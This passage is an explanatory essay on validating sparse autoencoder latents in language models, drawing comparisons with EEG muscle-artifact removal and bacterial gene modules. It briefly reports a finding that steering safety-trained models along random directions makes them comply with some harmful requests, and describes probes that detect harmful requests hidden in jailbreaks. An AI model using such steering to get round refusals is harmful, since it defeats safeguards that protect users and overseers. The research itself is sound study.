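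Researchers studying language models are at the greatest disadvantage when judging how closely a test resembles the real problem. Neuroscientists know a great deal about how neurons produce electrical signals, but their simulations still gave a different balance of precision and recall from real tissue. They noticed because they had 174 real neurons to check against. Choi and colleagues say it is unclear which of their 16 settings best reflects real activations, and no recording exists for them to check against.

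Planted features can also show which other tests to trust. In Choi and colleagues' experiments, agreement across runs tracked recovery of the true features even more closely for activations (a correlation of 0.99) than for directions. This supports using reruns as a partial substitute for ground truth. SpikeForest gives a reason for caution, because the checks that predicted accuracy in its tests changed from one program to the next. Agreement might also be weaker evidence for an SAE design that always converges to the same wrong answer.

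Hybrid recordings, a compromise used in spike sorting, could narrow the gap. Researchers add artificial spikes at known times to a real recording, so the background noise and the other neurons are genuine. The equivalent for a language model would be to choose a direction, add it to the model's real activations on 1% of tokens, and train an SAE on the result. The researcher could then calculate the precision and recall of the latent that matches the planted direction, and repeat the test with directions of different strengths and frequencies. An SAE design that missed most of the planted directions at realistic strengths would probably miss many of the model's own features too. Finding them all would still leave the SAE's other latents unconfirmed, just as the second electrode left 99 units unconfirmed.

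## Does it behave as expected under intervention?

Planted features test a separation method. To test a single component, researchers can change the source and check whether the component responds as its label implies, or change the component and check whether the system that produced the data responds as the label implies.

One test is to change the suspected source. If a component is muscle activity, for example, it should disappear when the muscles stop working. Changing the component itself is harder in brain research, because deleting it from an EEG recording doesn't affect the brain. In a language model, however, editing the activations changes what the model does next.

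### Paralysing the muscles

EEG electrodes pick up electrical signals from muscles in the scalp, face and neck as well as from the brain. Between 50 and 100 Hz, the muscle signals are five to 200 times as strong as the brain signals over much of the scalp. ICA users routinely label some components as muscle activity and discard them.

*Managing electromyogram contamination in scalp recordings* (Pope, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) tests how well this works using recordings from six healthy volunteers, who were EEG staff and other colleagues. A 128-channel system recorded them resting with their eyes closed, first normally and then during about an hour of drug-induced muscle paralysis with artificial ventilation.

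The most direct test would be to run ICA on the normal recording, apply the same weights to the paralysed one, and check that the muscle components fall to almost nothing. Pope and colleagues tested a consequence of this instead. They removed the muscle components from the normal recording and compared what was left with the same person's paralysed recording:

ratio = power after removing muscle components / power during paralysis

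Suppose the normal recording has a power of 30 in some frequency band, cleaning reduces it to 12, and the paralysed recording has a power of 4. The ratio of cleaned to paralysed power is 3, so two thirds of the remaining signal is probably still muscle. A ratio below 1 would suggest that cleaning had removed brain activity too.

Between 13 and 30 Hz, ICA removed the muscle signal effectively at nearly all electrodes. Above 30 Hz, the cleaned recordings were still heavily contaminated, so some components the researchers kept as brain activity must have contained a lot of muscle signal. The test doesn't show which ones, because it measures only the total. A ratio near 1 could also result from two errors that cancel out, such as lost brain activity and remaining muscle signal.

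*Automatic determination of EMG-contaminated components and validation of independent component analysis* (2016) used recordings from paralysed people to set a rule for labelling components. Power falls more steeply with frequency in brain activity than in muscle activity, so a component with a flat spectrum is probably muscle. Removing such components reduced contamination up to about 50 Hz, and known brain responses survived in three other groups of recordings. This is compatible with Pope and colleagues' result for 30 to 50 Hz, since contamination can fall substantially and still be heavy.

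Paralysis affects more than the muscles. Pope and colleagues found that the alpha rhythm, a slow wave strongest at the back of the head, was slightly stronger during paralysis than before it. They suggest that the volunteers were more alert beforehand and then relaxed.

The test can also reveal problems with measures that nobody suspected. *An experimental study of the effect of neuromuscular blockade on EEG-based measures* examined several ways of detecting whether a patient is conscious, including one based on how random the EEG looks. When awake people were paralysed, this randomness fell, most strongly at electrodes near large muscles, which showed that part of the apparent sign of consciousness was muscle activity.

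### Deleting a regulator gene

A gene module that reflects one transcription factor should change when researchers delete the gene for that factor. The module's activity should fall if the factor activates its targets and rise if the factor represses them.

There is evidence for both. In the bacterium that causes strep throat, FabT is a repressor, and *Elucidation of independently modulated genes in Streptococcus pyogenes* reports that the FabT module is highly active in strains without the *fabT* gene. In *E. coli*, the regulator KdpE switches on genes for taking up potassium when potassium is scarce. In *Elucidation of Regulatory Modes for Five Two-Component Systems in Escherichia coli*, Choudhary, Kleinmanns and colleagues (2020) grew bacteria without the KdpE gene in low potassium. Expression of *kdpD*, one of the five genes in the KdpE module, was less than 1% of its level in normal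 bacteria.

Deletion can also correct a label. *The Escherichia coli transcriptome mostly consists of independently regulated modules* linked two modules to the repressor PurR because most of their genes were known PurR targets (81% for PurR-1 and 70% for PurR-2). Deleting *purR* activated the genes for making purines, as expected for PurR-1, but left PurR-2 unchanged. PurR-2 consists almost entirely of genes for making pyrimidines, and the researchers concluded that a different mechanism probably controls it. Adding adenine, which activates PurR, to the growth medium had lowered both modules, but adenine also affects other parts of the cell, so that test couldn't show whether PurR controlled both.

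A deletion has little effect if the regulator was already inactive. Choudhary and colleagues deleted KdpE and four other regulators, each of which responds to a particular stress, and grew the bacteria with and without that stress. Each regulator has a partner gene, which encodes the sensor protein that activates it. The table shows how many times lower the partner gene's expression was in the deletion strain than in normal bacteria.

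| Deleted regulator | Stress | Reduction without stress | Reduction with stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaeR | Ethanol | 1.3-fold | 25-fold |
| CpxR | Ethanol | 4.6-fold | 15-fold |
| KdpE | Little potassium | 1.2-fold | 110-fold |
| PhoB | No phosphate | 2.9-fold | 9-fold |
| ZraR | Added zinc | None | 9-fold |

Without the stress, the reductions for BaeR, KdpE and ZraR were not statistically significant. A researcher who tested a *kdpE* deletion only in ordinary conditions might have wrongly rejected the KdpE module. *Diversity of Transcriptional Regulatory Adaptation in E. coli* avoids this mistake by first using module activities to check which of its eleven regulators are active in the growth medium, and finds that five are not.

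One weakness of testing a module by gene deletion is that the deleted gene may belong to the module, and its expression collapses whether or not the module is real. All five of Choudhary and colleagues' modules contain the gene for their own regulator, which is the gene researchers delete, so the evidence has to come from the other genes. The ZraR module has only two genes, *zraR* and *zraP*, so only *zraP* can provide that evidence.

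The second weakness is circularity. Choudhary and colleagues ran ICA on data that included the deletion strains, and ICA can turn a deletion into a component of its own. One of their modules, CpxR-KO, consists of genes whose expression changed because *cpxR* was missing. *The transcriptional regulatory network of the Escherichia coli MG1655 reference strain* also found that including data from altered strains changes which genes belong to a module. A stricter test would find the modules without the deletion strains, then calculate the modules' activities in those strains. The calculation is routine, and the first *E. coli* study did it for eight strains using modules it had already found.

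Deleting a regulator also affects many genes besides its direct targets. Without *baeR*, 328 genes changed expression under ethanol, but BaeR bound to the DNA near only nine of them. The rest presumably changed because other genes had changed first, or because the cells were under more stress. The BaeR module contained just three genes. ICA and binding experiments help to identify the direct targets, which deletion alone can't do.

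### Changing the task

Researchers can't remove a brain network from a healthy volunteer, so they often change the volunteer's task instead. In *Measurement of dynamic task related functional networks using MEG* (2017), O'Neill, Tewarie and colleagues recorded the brain's magnetic field with magnetoencephalography (MEG) during two tasks. In the first, 15 people pressed a button whenever they chose, about once every 30 seconds. In the second, 19 people saw two shapes, waited seven seconds, and judged whether a third shape matched either of them.

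O'Neill and colleagues divided the cortex into 78 regions and measured how strongly each pair of regions was connected in overlapping six-second windows. They then used ICA to group connections that strengthened and weakened together, which gave ten components per task. They tested whether each component's strength changed reliably at particular moments of the task.

For their main null, they flipped the sign of about half the participants' curves of component strength, then averaged all the curves. If the task affects everyone in the same way, the flipped and unflipped curves mostly cancel. Suppose four participants' curves have the values 3, 2, 4 and 3 at some moment, an average of 3. Flipping any two gives an average between −0.5 and 0.5, so the real average stands out. If the values are 3, −2, 4 and −3, the average is 0.5, but flipping two can give anything from −3 to 3, so 0.5 is unremarkable.

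They did this for every possible choice of participants, 6,435 for the button task and 92,378 for the memory task. A component also had to pass a test against a second null that used randomly chosen trial start times. After correction for the number of components and time periods, two of the ten components changed significantly in the button task, including one that linked areas for movement and touch, and nine of the ten changed significantly in the memory task.

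This is weaker evidence than paralysis or gene deletion because a task changes many things at once. A shape on the screen affects vision, attention, eye movements and preparation to press a button, so a component that responds to the task could reflect any of them. When nine of ten components pass, the test does little to separate good labels from bad ones. The button task is arguably not an intervention, since the participants decided when to press. A component that doesn't respond may still be a genuine network that the task doesn't involve, as O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge.

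### Editing the text

Editing a language model's input text is the counterpart of paralysing a muscle. If a latent supposedly tracks French, a researcher can translate a French passage into English, keep everything else the same, and check whether the latent switches off.

The choice of edits matters. Suppose that latent A tracks French and latent B tracks accented letters:

| Text | Latent A | Latent B |
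|---|---|---|
| A recipe in French | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| The same recipe in English | 0 | 0 |
| The French recipe without its accents | 2.9 | 0.2 |
| The English recipe with "crème brûlée" added | 0.1 | 2.4 |

Translation alone can't tell the two latents apart. The last two edits can, because each changes the accents and leaves the language almost unchanged.

Most language models read from left to right, which gives these experiments a built-in control. If a latent's activation changes before the edited word, something is wrong with the experiment. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give the example of "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal". The model's activations on "bar" are the same in both sentences because the words that distinguish the meanings come later, so a latent for drinking places can respond only from "closes" onwards.

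Writing good edits for thousands of latents takes a lot of work, so researchers have begun to automate it. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to list words related to each concept that have more than one meaning, and to write passages that use them in a different sense. For example, a latent for river banks should ignore a passage about a bank that lends money. These passages are less precise than minimal edits because they differ from the positive examples in more than the meaning of one word, but they catch latents that respond to spelling rather than meaning.

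One run per text is enough because the model has no noise to average out. The remaining uncertainty is whether the chosen texts are representative.

### Adding and removing a direction

To find out whether later layers respond to a latent's direction, researchers edit the activation vector while the model is running. Steering adds a multiple of the decoder vector d:

x′ = x + αd

If x = (2, 1), d = (0.6, 0.8) and α = 5, the edited vector x + αd is (2 + 3, 1 + 4) = (5, 5). The model then continues its computation from (5, 5) instead of (2, 1).

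Another method is to *clamp* a latent to a chosen value. Jørgensen and Hansen describe the steps. The SAE encodes x, the researcher replaces the latent's activation z with α, and the decoder rebuilds the vector. The researcher then adds back the SAE's original reconstruction error, so that the SAE's inaccuracy doesn't affect the result. All the other latents contribute the same amount before and after, so they cancel, and the whole procedure reduces to

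x′ = x + (α − z)d

Clamping a latent from 2 to 100 adds 98 times its decoder vector. Ablation is the special case α = 0, which subtracts zd.

In the best-known demonstration, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) found a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. When they clamped it to ten times its highest normal value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

### How well latents steer

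Wu and colleagues built their benchmark to measure how often such edits work. They took 500 concepts for each of four model layers from the descriptions of public SAE latents for two sizes of Gemma 2. They steered the model towards a concept while it answered ordinary instructions. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent.

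The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so the lowest rating counts most. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3/(½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5, and a single 0 makes the whole score 0. The researchers chose the steering strength on half of the instructions and measured the score on the other half.

Asking the model to include the concept worked best, followed by finetuning, which is further training on examples. SAE latents did worse than both, and worse than the difference in means, which is the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. Wu and colleagues concluded that SAEs were not competitive.

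This is a serious result for anyone who wants to control a model with SAE latents, but it is weaker evidence about whether the latents are genuine. If steering made the model talk about bridges and ignore the question, the overall score would be 0, even though the latent had exactly the effect you would expect from its label. The labels are also a problem. They describe the texts that activate a latent, so a latent might have a strong effect that its label doesn't mention.

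Arad, Mueller and Belinkov addressed the second problem in *SAEs Are Good for Steering if You Select the Right Features* (2025). They distinguished latents that mainly reflect the model's input from latents that have a recognisable effect on its output, and found that few latents do both well. When they discarded latents with little effect on the output, SAE steering improved two- to threefold.

Jørgensen and Hansen also changed the labels. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball", and looked for latents whose activity matched a tag. They kept the 50 best pairs of latent and tag for each forum and chose the steering strength separately for each pair. On Gemma-2-9B, latents from several forums then scored about as well as LoRA, a common finetuning method, but prompting was still better.

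Some of the improvement came from simpler labels, since prompting also scored higher with the new labels than with the old ones. But when Jørgensen and Hansen looked only at whether the answers included the concept, steering nearly caught up with prompting, which it hadn't done with the old labels. The selected latents steered better than random latents when both kept their original labels, so the choice of latents mattered too.

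They also found that Arad and colleagues' filter made only a modest difference. Latents whose activity closely matched a topic mostly steered towards that topic, even without any check of their effect on the output. This gives some support to the claim that labels based on text can also describe a latent's effects. But the sample was very selective (50 pairs per forum from SAEs of about 131,000 latents), so the result doesn't show that a typical latent behaves this way.

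### Perturbing a chain of features

A single steering result tests one prediction, that more of the latent produces more of the concept. A more detailed test is to predict how several components affect each other. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues on Anthropic's interpretability team did this in 2025 with *attribution graphs*, introduced in *Circuit Tracing*. They replaced parts of a model with a sparse approximation, then calculated how strongly each active feature in it contributed to later features and to the output.

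Their best-known example is a prompt that asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas lead to features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". If the graph is right, replacing the Texas features with those of another state should change the answer to that state's capital. When the team replaced them with California features, the model answered "Sacramento".

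The edit worked in the original model, not just in the approximation, which matters because the approximation gave the same top prediction as the original model in only about half of cases. The Sacramento result is also much stronger evidence than a steered model mentioning California, because the edit changed an intermediate step and the model carried out the next step correctly.

This is still a selected example, and the team reported that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also often had to push features well beyond their natural values to get the expected effect, for instance to negative values to switch a feature off. A feature that captured the whole mechanism shouldn't need this.

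### When an edit works for the wrong reason

A successful edit shows that the model's output depends on the edited direction. That isn't enough to show that the model uses this direction when nobody is editing it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda demonstrated the difference in 2023, in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*

They studied *patching*, which copies the amount of one direction from one run of the model into another. If v is a direction of length one, x_A the activation in run A and x_B the activation in run B, patching replaces x_B with

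x_B + ((x_A − x_B) · v) v

In a toy example, an activation has two entries. The first is +1 on French text and −1 on English text, but no later layer reads it. The second pushes the output towards French words when positive, but is 0 on every text the model processes. The activation is therefore (1, 0) for French and (−1, 0) for English, and this part of the model has no influence on the language of the output.

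A researcher now patches the direction v = (0.71, 0.71) from the French run into the English run. The difference between the runs is (2, 0), and its dot product with v is about 1.41. Adding 1.41v, which is (1, 1), to the English run's activation (−1, 0) gives (0, 1). The second entry becomes 1, so the model switches to French.

The successful edit does not show that v is the model's French direction. Patching the first entry alone has no effect because later layers don't use it, and patching the second alone has no effect because it is 0 in both runs. Copying the whole activation from the French run also has no effect. The edit worked only because v combines the first entry, which tracks the language, with the second, which affects the output. The edit therefore used variation in the first entry to set the second to a value that never occurs naturally.

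Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in GPT-2 Small, in a task where the model must identify which of two people receives something. The direction was in a feedforward block that earlier research hadn't found important for the task. Its effect largely disappeared when they removed the part of it that the block's output weights ignore.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that the definition of an illusion was too broad, because it would also reject some widely accepted explanations, and that the examples partly reflected how Makelov's team had searched for directions. Makelov's team chose directions for their effect on the output, which favours this kind of mixture. An ordinary SAE is instead trained only to rebuild activations, so it is unlikely to include an entry that never varies.

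Strong steering brings the problem back. Suppose a latent's decoder vector is (0.995, 0.1), with the same two entries as before. At a natural activation of 2, the latent changes the second entry by only 0.2. Steering with α = 100 changes it by 10, and the model may switch to French even though the latent normally has almost no effect. Jørgensen and Hansen used strengths from 100 to 575.

Large edits have effects even when the direction means nothing. Gemma-2-9B's activations have 3,584 dimensions, so a random vector of length 575 typically shifts the activation by about 9.6 along any given direction, including those the model uses. In *The Rogue Scalpel* (2025), Korznikov and colleagues found that steering safety-trained models along random directions made them comply with some harmful requests they would otherwise have refused. A steering result therefore needs a comparison with random vectors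 of the same length. Korznikov and colleagues' frozen SAEs, described earlier, are another reason for caution, because a dictionary confined to near-random directions matched a trained one on causal editing.

Strong steering also weakens everything else in the activation. If the added vector is as long as the original and perpendicular to it, the sum is 41% longer. Many models rescale activations to a standard length before the next computation, which shrinks all the original content to 71% of its strength. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model. Some of a concept's apparent effect may come from this weakening of the original content.

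Ablation is safer because it removes only what was there, but it can miss real effects. If a model represents French in three latents and any one of them is enough for later layers, removing one won't change anything.

A better experiment combines edits to the text with edits to the activations. Suppose translating a passage into French raises the latent from 0 to 3 and makes a French next word much more likely. The researcher can add 3d to the activation in the English run, matching the change in the latent that the translation caused, and measure how much of the shift towards French this reproduces. The researcher can also subtract 3d in the French run and measure how much of the shift disappears. Both edits are at natural strength, so neither result can depend on an extreme value of α. Patching a random direction and the whole activation in the same way would guard against the illusion,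 because a direction that has more effect than the entire activation is suspicious.

### What exact intervention leaves open

Interventions are easier to run on language models than on people or bacteria. Pope and colleagues had to paralyse six awake volunteers with a drug and keep them on a ventilator, and their group has reused the recordings for more than a decade. Deleting a gene requires building a new bacterial strain, and the deletion then changes the activity of hundreds of other genes. With a language model, researchers can run the same passage twice, changing a single latent the second time, and any later difference must come from that change. They can repeat this for thousands of latents at any strength and undo each edit perfectly.

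But a deleted gene was in the cell before anyone ran ICA, while researchers define the direction they ablate. In the earlier example, a₁ = (1,0,0) and a₂ = (0,1,0) generated the data, and b₁ = (2,1,0) belonged to the rival dictionary. Suppose that the model's output rises by 3 for each unit along a₁ and by 1 for each unit along a₂. Scaled to length one, b₁ is (0.89, 0.45, 0), so a unit step along it raises the output by 3 × 0.89 + 0.45, or about 3.1, which is more than a unit step along either a₁ or a₂ does.

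Every direction that overlaps with something the model reads will have an effect, and a long enough list of directions can account for all of these effects. The model's nonlinear steps might help choose between dictionaries. If one later neuron responds only when the amount of a₁ passes a threshold, and another only when a₂ does, then steering along a₁ will switch on one neuron and steering along b₁ will eventually switch on both. This test requires knowing which thresholds to look for. When the output changes smoothly with the activation, intervention can measure how much each direction matters but can't determine which directions are the model's own.

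## Does it predict anything it was not fitted to?

Intervention can't distinguish between two dictionaries that both account for a model's behaviour. A different kind of evidence for a component is that it can be used to predict something that played no part in finding it. The component may help with a task, such as working out from an EEG recording what a person was doing, or it may point to a previously unknown fact, which researchers then check. Researchers report help with a task more often, but it is weaker evidence that a component is a genuine source.

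### Components that help with a task

Pfister, Weichwald and colleagues (2018), in *Robustifying Independent Component Analysis by Adjusting for Group-Wise Stationary Noise*, designed an ICA method called coroICA for recordings from several people. Their model is

X = AS + H

The mixing matrix A is the same for everyone. H is noise whose statistical properties can differ between people but stay the same throughout each person's recording. Ordinary ICA has no such term, so noise that reaches several electrodes at once can end up in its components.

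Because the properties of H don't change, its contribution cancels when we compare two stretches of the same recording. If S and H are independent, then

Cov₁(X) − Cov₂(X) = A (Cov₁(S) − Cov₂(S)) Aᵀ

where Cov₁ and Cov₂ are the covariance matrices in the two stretches. Suppose an electrode's signal has a variance of 14 in one stretch and 9 in another, and noise contributes 6 to both. The difference of 5 comes from the sources alone. This only works if the sources change over time, for instance in how strongly they vary.

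Pfister and colleagues wanted a single unmixing matrix that also works for people whose data it was not fitted to, as a brain-computer interface would need. EEG has no ground truth to compare the result with, so they used classification accuracy as a proxy for signal quality. A classifier should identify what a person was doing more accurately if the method has separated the signals well.

High accuracy on a new person is good evidence that the components aren't flukes of the original group. It is much weaker evidence that each component is one source, because a mixture can classify better than the sources it contains. Suppose two brain areas both respond to a task. The activity of each averages 1 during the task and −1 at rest, with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1. A classifier that uses either area alone is right 84% of the time. If it uses their sum, the noise partly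 averages out and the accuracy rises to 92%. The first principal component of these data is proportional to that sum, so it classifies better than either genuine source.

Some classifiers can't tell the two apart at all. A linear classifier gives each component a weight and adds up the results. If the components are s = Wx and the weights are c, its score is

c · (Wx) = (Wᵀc) · x

A linear classifier with weights c on all the components gives the same answers as one with weights Wᵀc on the raw electrodes. A classifier on all the principal components can also give the same answers, because both transforms are invertible. The choice of W matters only if the classifier is limited to a few components, has a penalty on its weights, or uses nonlinear features such as each component's power.

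### Components that point to a new fact

The *E. coli* module for the regulator MetJ led to a prediction of the stronger kind, that MetJ also binds next to the six genes that weren't known targets. The binding experiment described earlier found sites next to all six.

This result would be very surprising if the six genes were in the module for some other reason, because a typical regulator binds next to only a small share of a bacterium's genes. The six genes may not be independent successes, though, because bacteria often copy neighbouring genes together, so one binding site can serve several. The test could also have failed, as it did for the PurR-2 module, whose genes did not respond when researchers deleted *purR*.

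A successful prediction is stronger evidence for a genuine source the less likely it would have been without one. Suppose a genuine component would improve a classifier with probability 0.9 and a mixture would do so with probability 0.7. An improvement then multiplies the odds that the component is genuine by only 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3. If a genuine component would predict the binding sites with probability 0.9 and a mixture with probability 0.01, a correct prediction multiplies the odds by 90.

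### Sparse probing

For language models, the usual prediction task is *sparse probing*, which tests whether a few latents are enough to detect a concept. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on texts labelled as having or not having the concept, and compute the SAE's latents for each text.
2. For each latent, subtract its average activation on the texts without the concept from its average on the texts with it.
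3. Keep the k latents with the largest differences, ignoring the sign.
4. Train a classifier on those k latents and score it on held-out texts.

Suppose the concept is basketball, and three latents have average activations of 2.0, 5.0 and 0.6 on basketball texts and 0.1, 4.6 and 0 on other texts. The differences are 1.9, 0.4 and 0.6, so with k = 1 the method keeps the first latent. The third might be active on every basketball text and on nothing else, but the method would drop it because its activations are small.

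SAE training never uses the labels, so a latent that separates the two labeled groups predicts something it wasn't fitted to. But a high score should be compared with baselines. In Korznikov and colleagues' probing tests, single latents from SAEs with frozen random parts scored nearly as well as those from ordinary SAEs, and other methods can read the same concept from the model's activations without an SAE.

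Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, made that second comparison on 113 datasets, with tasks that included recognising basketball players' names, happy tweets and front-page headlines. The main experiments used Gemma-2-9B, with public SAEs of up to about a million latents and k of 16 or 128. The five baselines, all applied directly to the model's activations, were logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, decision trees (XGBoost) and a small neural network.

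They asked whether a practitioner who already has the baselines would gain anything from adding SAE probes. For each dataset, they picked the method that did best on validation data and measured it on separate test data. The score was the AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random text with the concept above a random text without it (0.5 for guessing).

With plenty of balanced data, this procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test performance fell slightly. Adding a method to choose from can lower test performance because validation scores are partly luck. If logistic regression scores 0.90 on validation and an SAE probe scores 0.91, the practitioner picks the SAE probe, even if the test scores turn out to be 0.89 and 0.87.

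Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAEs to do better in harder conditions, where a short list of meaningful latents might protect the classifier from overfitting. They tried training sets as small as two examples, very unbalanced classes, and randomly flipping up to half the labels. SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement on average in any of these conditions. The probes also often did worse than logistic regression when the test texts differed from the training texts, for example by being in another language.

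This was partly because some of the chosen latents had little to do with the concept. In a task of detecting the phrase "living room" in a sentence, one of the top eight latents responded to materials for scientific experiments. Keeping only the latent for living rooms raised the AUC on the changed texts by 0.024. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* reports that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once the researchers found a strong baseline.

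### Detecting harmful requests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a similar test in 2025 on a single task that matters for safety. They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B to detect harmful intent in users' requests. Some harmful requests came with *jailbreaks*, text designed to get round a model's refusals. Other requests included harmful-looking text but were innocuous, because the user only asked how many words it contained. The final test used datasets, jailbreaks and innocuous rewordings that hadn't appeared in training.

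An ordinary linear probe on the full activations scored an AUC of 1.0 in training and about 0.999 on the new jailbreaks. The best single SAE latent couldn't fit the training data. About 20 latents could, and they also did well on new examples of the same kind, but they were clearly worse on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

Another experiment showed that the SAE had lost relevant information. The team trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction, which combines all the latents, and compared them with probes on the original activations. The reconstruction probes were only 0.002 worse on new examples of the same kind but 0.048 worse on the new jailbreaks, so testing only on ordinary held-out text would have missed most of the problem.

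The results were evidence against the hope that SAE latents are the concepts people need. Because of these and other negative findings, the DeepMind team gave basic SAE research a lower priority, though it didn't consider SAEs useless.

These results are much weaker evidence about whether any particular latent is genuine. The team gives two explanations for the gap. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of the model's own concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would do badly with only a few latents. Or the model may have the right concepts, but the SAE failed to learn them. Under either explanation, a latent for violent language could still be one of the model's features, and its failure to detect harmful intent would be as unsurprising as a single neuron's failure to predict what a rat is about to do.

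### ICA on the same benchmark

If SAE latents are the model's own units, they should concentrate concepts better than directions from a method with a different objective. Liu and Han's ICA components allow that comparison. Liu and Han used *SAEBench* (2025), a standard set of eight tests for SAEs. *SAEBench* found that gains on indirect measures of quality don't reliably improve practical performance.

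For sparse probing, Liu and Han averaged each feature's activations over a text and chose the k features that best separated the classes. They did this on eight datasets, at two layers in each of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B. An ICA component can be negative, so they split each into a positive and a negative half, which gives at most 1,536 features for GPT-2 Small.

ICA was competitive with public SAEs that have many times more features. It consistently beat principal components and ITDA, another method that avoids most of the computation needed to train a dictionary. On one Gemma layer, SAEs restricted to smaller dictionaries did worse than ICA.

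Their second test was *targeted probe perturbation* (TPP). They trained one classifier per class, set the N features most associated with one class to zero, and measured how much accuracy each classifier lost. Suppose that setting the world news features to zero lowers the accuracy of the world news classifier from 0.95 to 0.65, and the accuracy of the others from 0.95 to 0.90. The score is the difference between the two drops, 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25.

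ICA beat the public SAEs when N, the number of features removed, was small or medium, but its advantage faded as N approached 500. *Independent Component Analysis for LLM activations*, the project's website, attributes this to the size of the ICA basis. For GPT-2 Small, 500 features are about a third of the ICA basis, so removing them also damages the other classes, but they are only a few per cent of an SAE with tens of thousands of latents.

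These results undermine the argument that SAE latents must be the model's own features because a few of them are enough to detect a concept. A few ICA components do about as well, although many of them have no close counterpart among the latents. Principal components were consistently worse, so not every set of directions works equally well. Perhaps ICA and SAEs each recover some real features, or perhaps strongly non-Gaussian directions tend to be good detectors whether or not the model uses them. Sparse probing can't distinguish between these explanations.

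### Whether the benchmarks are reliable

Similar scores for ICA and SAEs also mean little if the benchmark is too noisy to detect a difference. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) checked six of SAEBench's tests.

He first ran each test five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed, so any variation was noise. If s is the standard deviation across runs, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of s√2. With only five runs to estimate s, the difference has to exceed about 2.78 × s√2, or 3.93s, to be significant at the 5% level.

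| Test | Mean score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.852 | 0.012 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |
| TPP, 500 latents | 0.345 | 0.039 |

With 50 latents, two TPP scores must differ by almost as much as the average score for the difference to be meaningful. Averaging over several runs, layers and datasets reduces the required difference.

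Chanin tested whether better SAEs get better benchmark scores. He trained 35 SAEs on artificial data with 16,384 known features. Each SAE had 4,096 latents, so he expected it to learn roughly the 4,096 most common features. He then compared the benchmark scores with two measures of true quality: how closely the decoder vectors matched the known features, and how accurately the latents detected when those features were active. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the benchmark score and the true measure put the SAEs in the same order.

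| Test | Correlation with accuracy of directions | Correlation with accuracy of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Sparse probing, 16 latents | 0.49 | −0.22 |
| TPP, 10 latents | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP, 100 latents | 0.46 | −0.57 |
| TPP, 500 latents | 0.60 | −0.49 |

The probing rows are for concepts that correspond to a single feature. When a concept combined two or three features, probing tracked the accuracy of directions more closely, at 0.87 with 16 latents. TPP with few latents, where ICA did best against the SAEs, was unrelated to the accuracy of directions and negatively related to the accuracy of detection. TPP scores at 500 latents also fell as SAEs were trained on a real language model, as if training made them worse. A related SAEBench test, *spurious correlation removal*, scored a perfect dictionary built from the true features below 11 of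 the 35 trained SAEs.

Chanin recommends against using either test. Liu and Han cite his audit and treat TPP only as a diagnostic, which seems right. Their TPP result is therefore very weak evidence that ICA components are better than SAE latents.

Sparse probing is more reliable, but its scores can reach a ceiling. With 16 latents, nearly all of Chanin's SAEs detected single features with more than 99% accuracy, even though their average cosine with the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Scores on real text are further from the ceiling, so ties there may be more meaningful. Chanin's most reliable test was a version of sparse probing that uses Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets, but even this had difficulty distinguishing variants of one design. When he trained four variants with three seeds each, only seven of 34 measures distinguished them reliably, and four of those measured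 reconstruction.

### Discoveries made with latents

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* that the negative results share a limitation, which is that in probing and steering the researcher names the concept in advance. There are many other ways to find or produce a known concept, so they argue that SAEs should be more useful for listing concepts that nobody thought to look for. In a later version, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, they say only that SAEs "may be less effective" on known concepts.

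Rajiv Movva and colleagues trained an SAE on a model's numerical representations of news headlines and looked for latents that predicted readers' engagement. The SAE had latents for protests, cats and "how to" instructions, among others. This is a sensible way to generate hypotheses, but a hypothesis can be right regardless of what suggested it. If headlines about protests also attract more readers in new data, that confirms a fact about readers, but it doesn't show that the model has a protest feature.

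A discovery made with a latent supports that latent only if its label gave a reason to expect the discovery. In a small example from the DeepMind team, harmful and harmless requests came from different datasets, and one of the latents that best separated them seemed to respond to question marks. If that label was right, only one dataset should contain questions. The team checked and found that the harmful examples were all instructions, while the harmless ones included questions. A probe could have scored well by detecting punctuation, so they cleaned the data.

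The DeepMind team also describes a latent in Kantamneni and colleagues' work that classified sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. It was about as accurate as the dataset's labels, because many of those labels were wrong. Where the latent and a label disagree, a reader can check the sentence without looking at the model.

Kantamneni and colleagues showed that simpler methods can find problems like these, for example by looking at the texts that most strongly activate an ordinary linear probe. This weakens the claim that researchers need SAEs, but it supports the claim that the latents are genuine, because a second method found the same property of the data.

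A label also predicts how a component will respond to new sentences. Liu and Han had a second expert test 127 of their ICA labels by writing matched sentences that should and shouldn't activate the component. The expert judged 121 labels supported and the other six partly supported. However, the expert had seen the original label and evidence, and the test concerns only the component's own activity, so it has the same weakness as automatic explanations.

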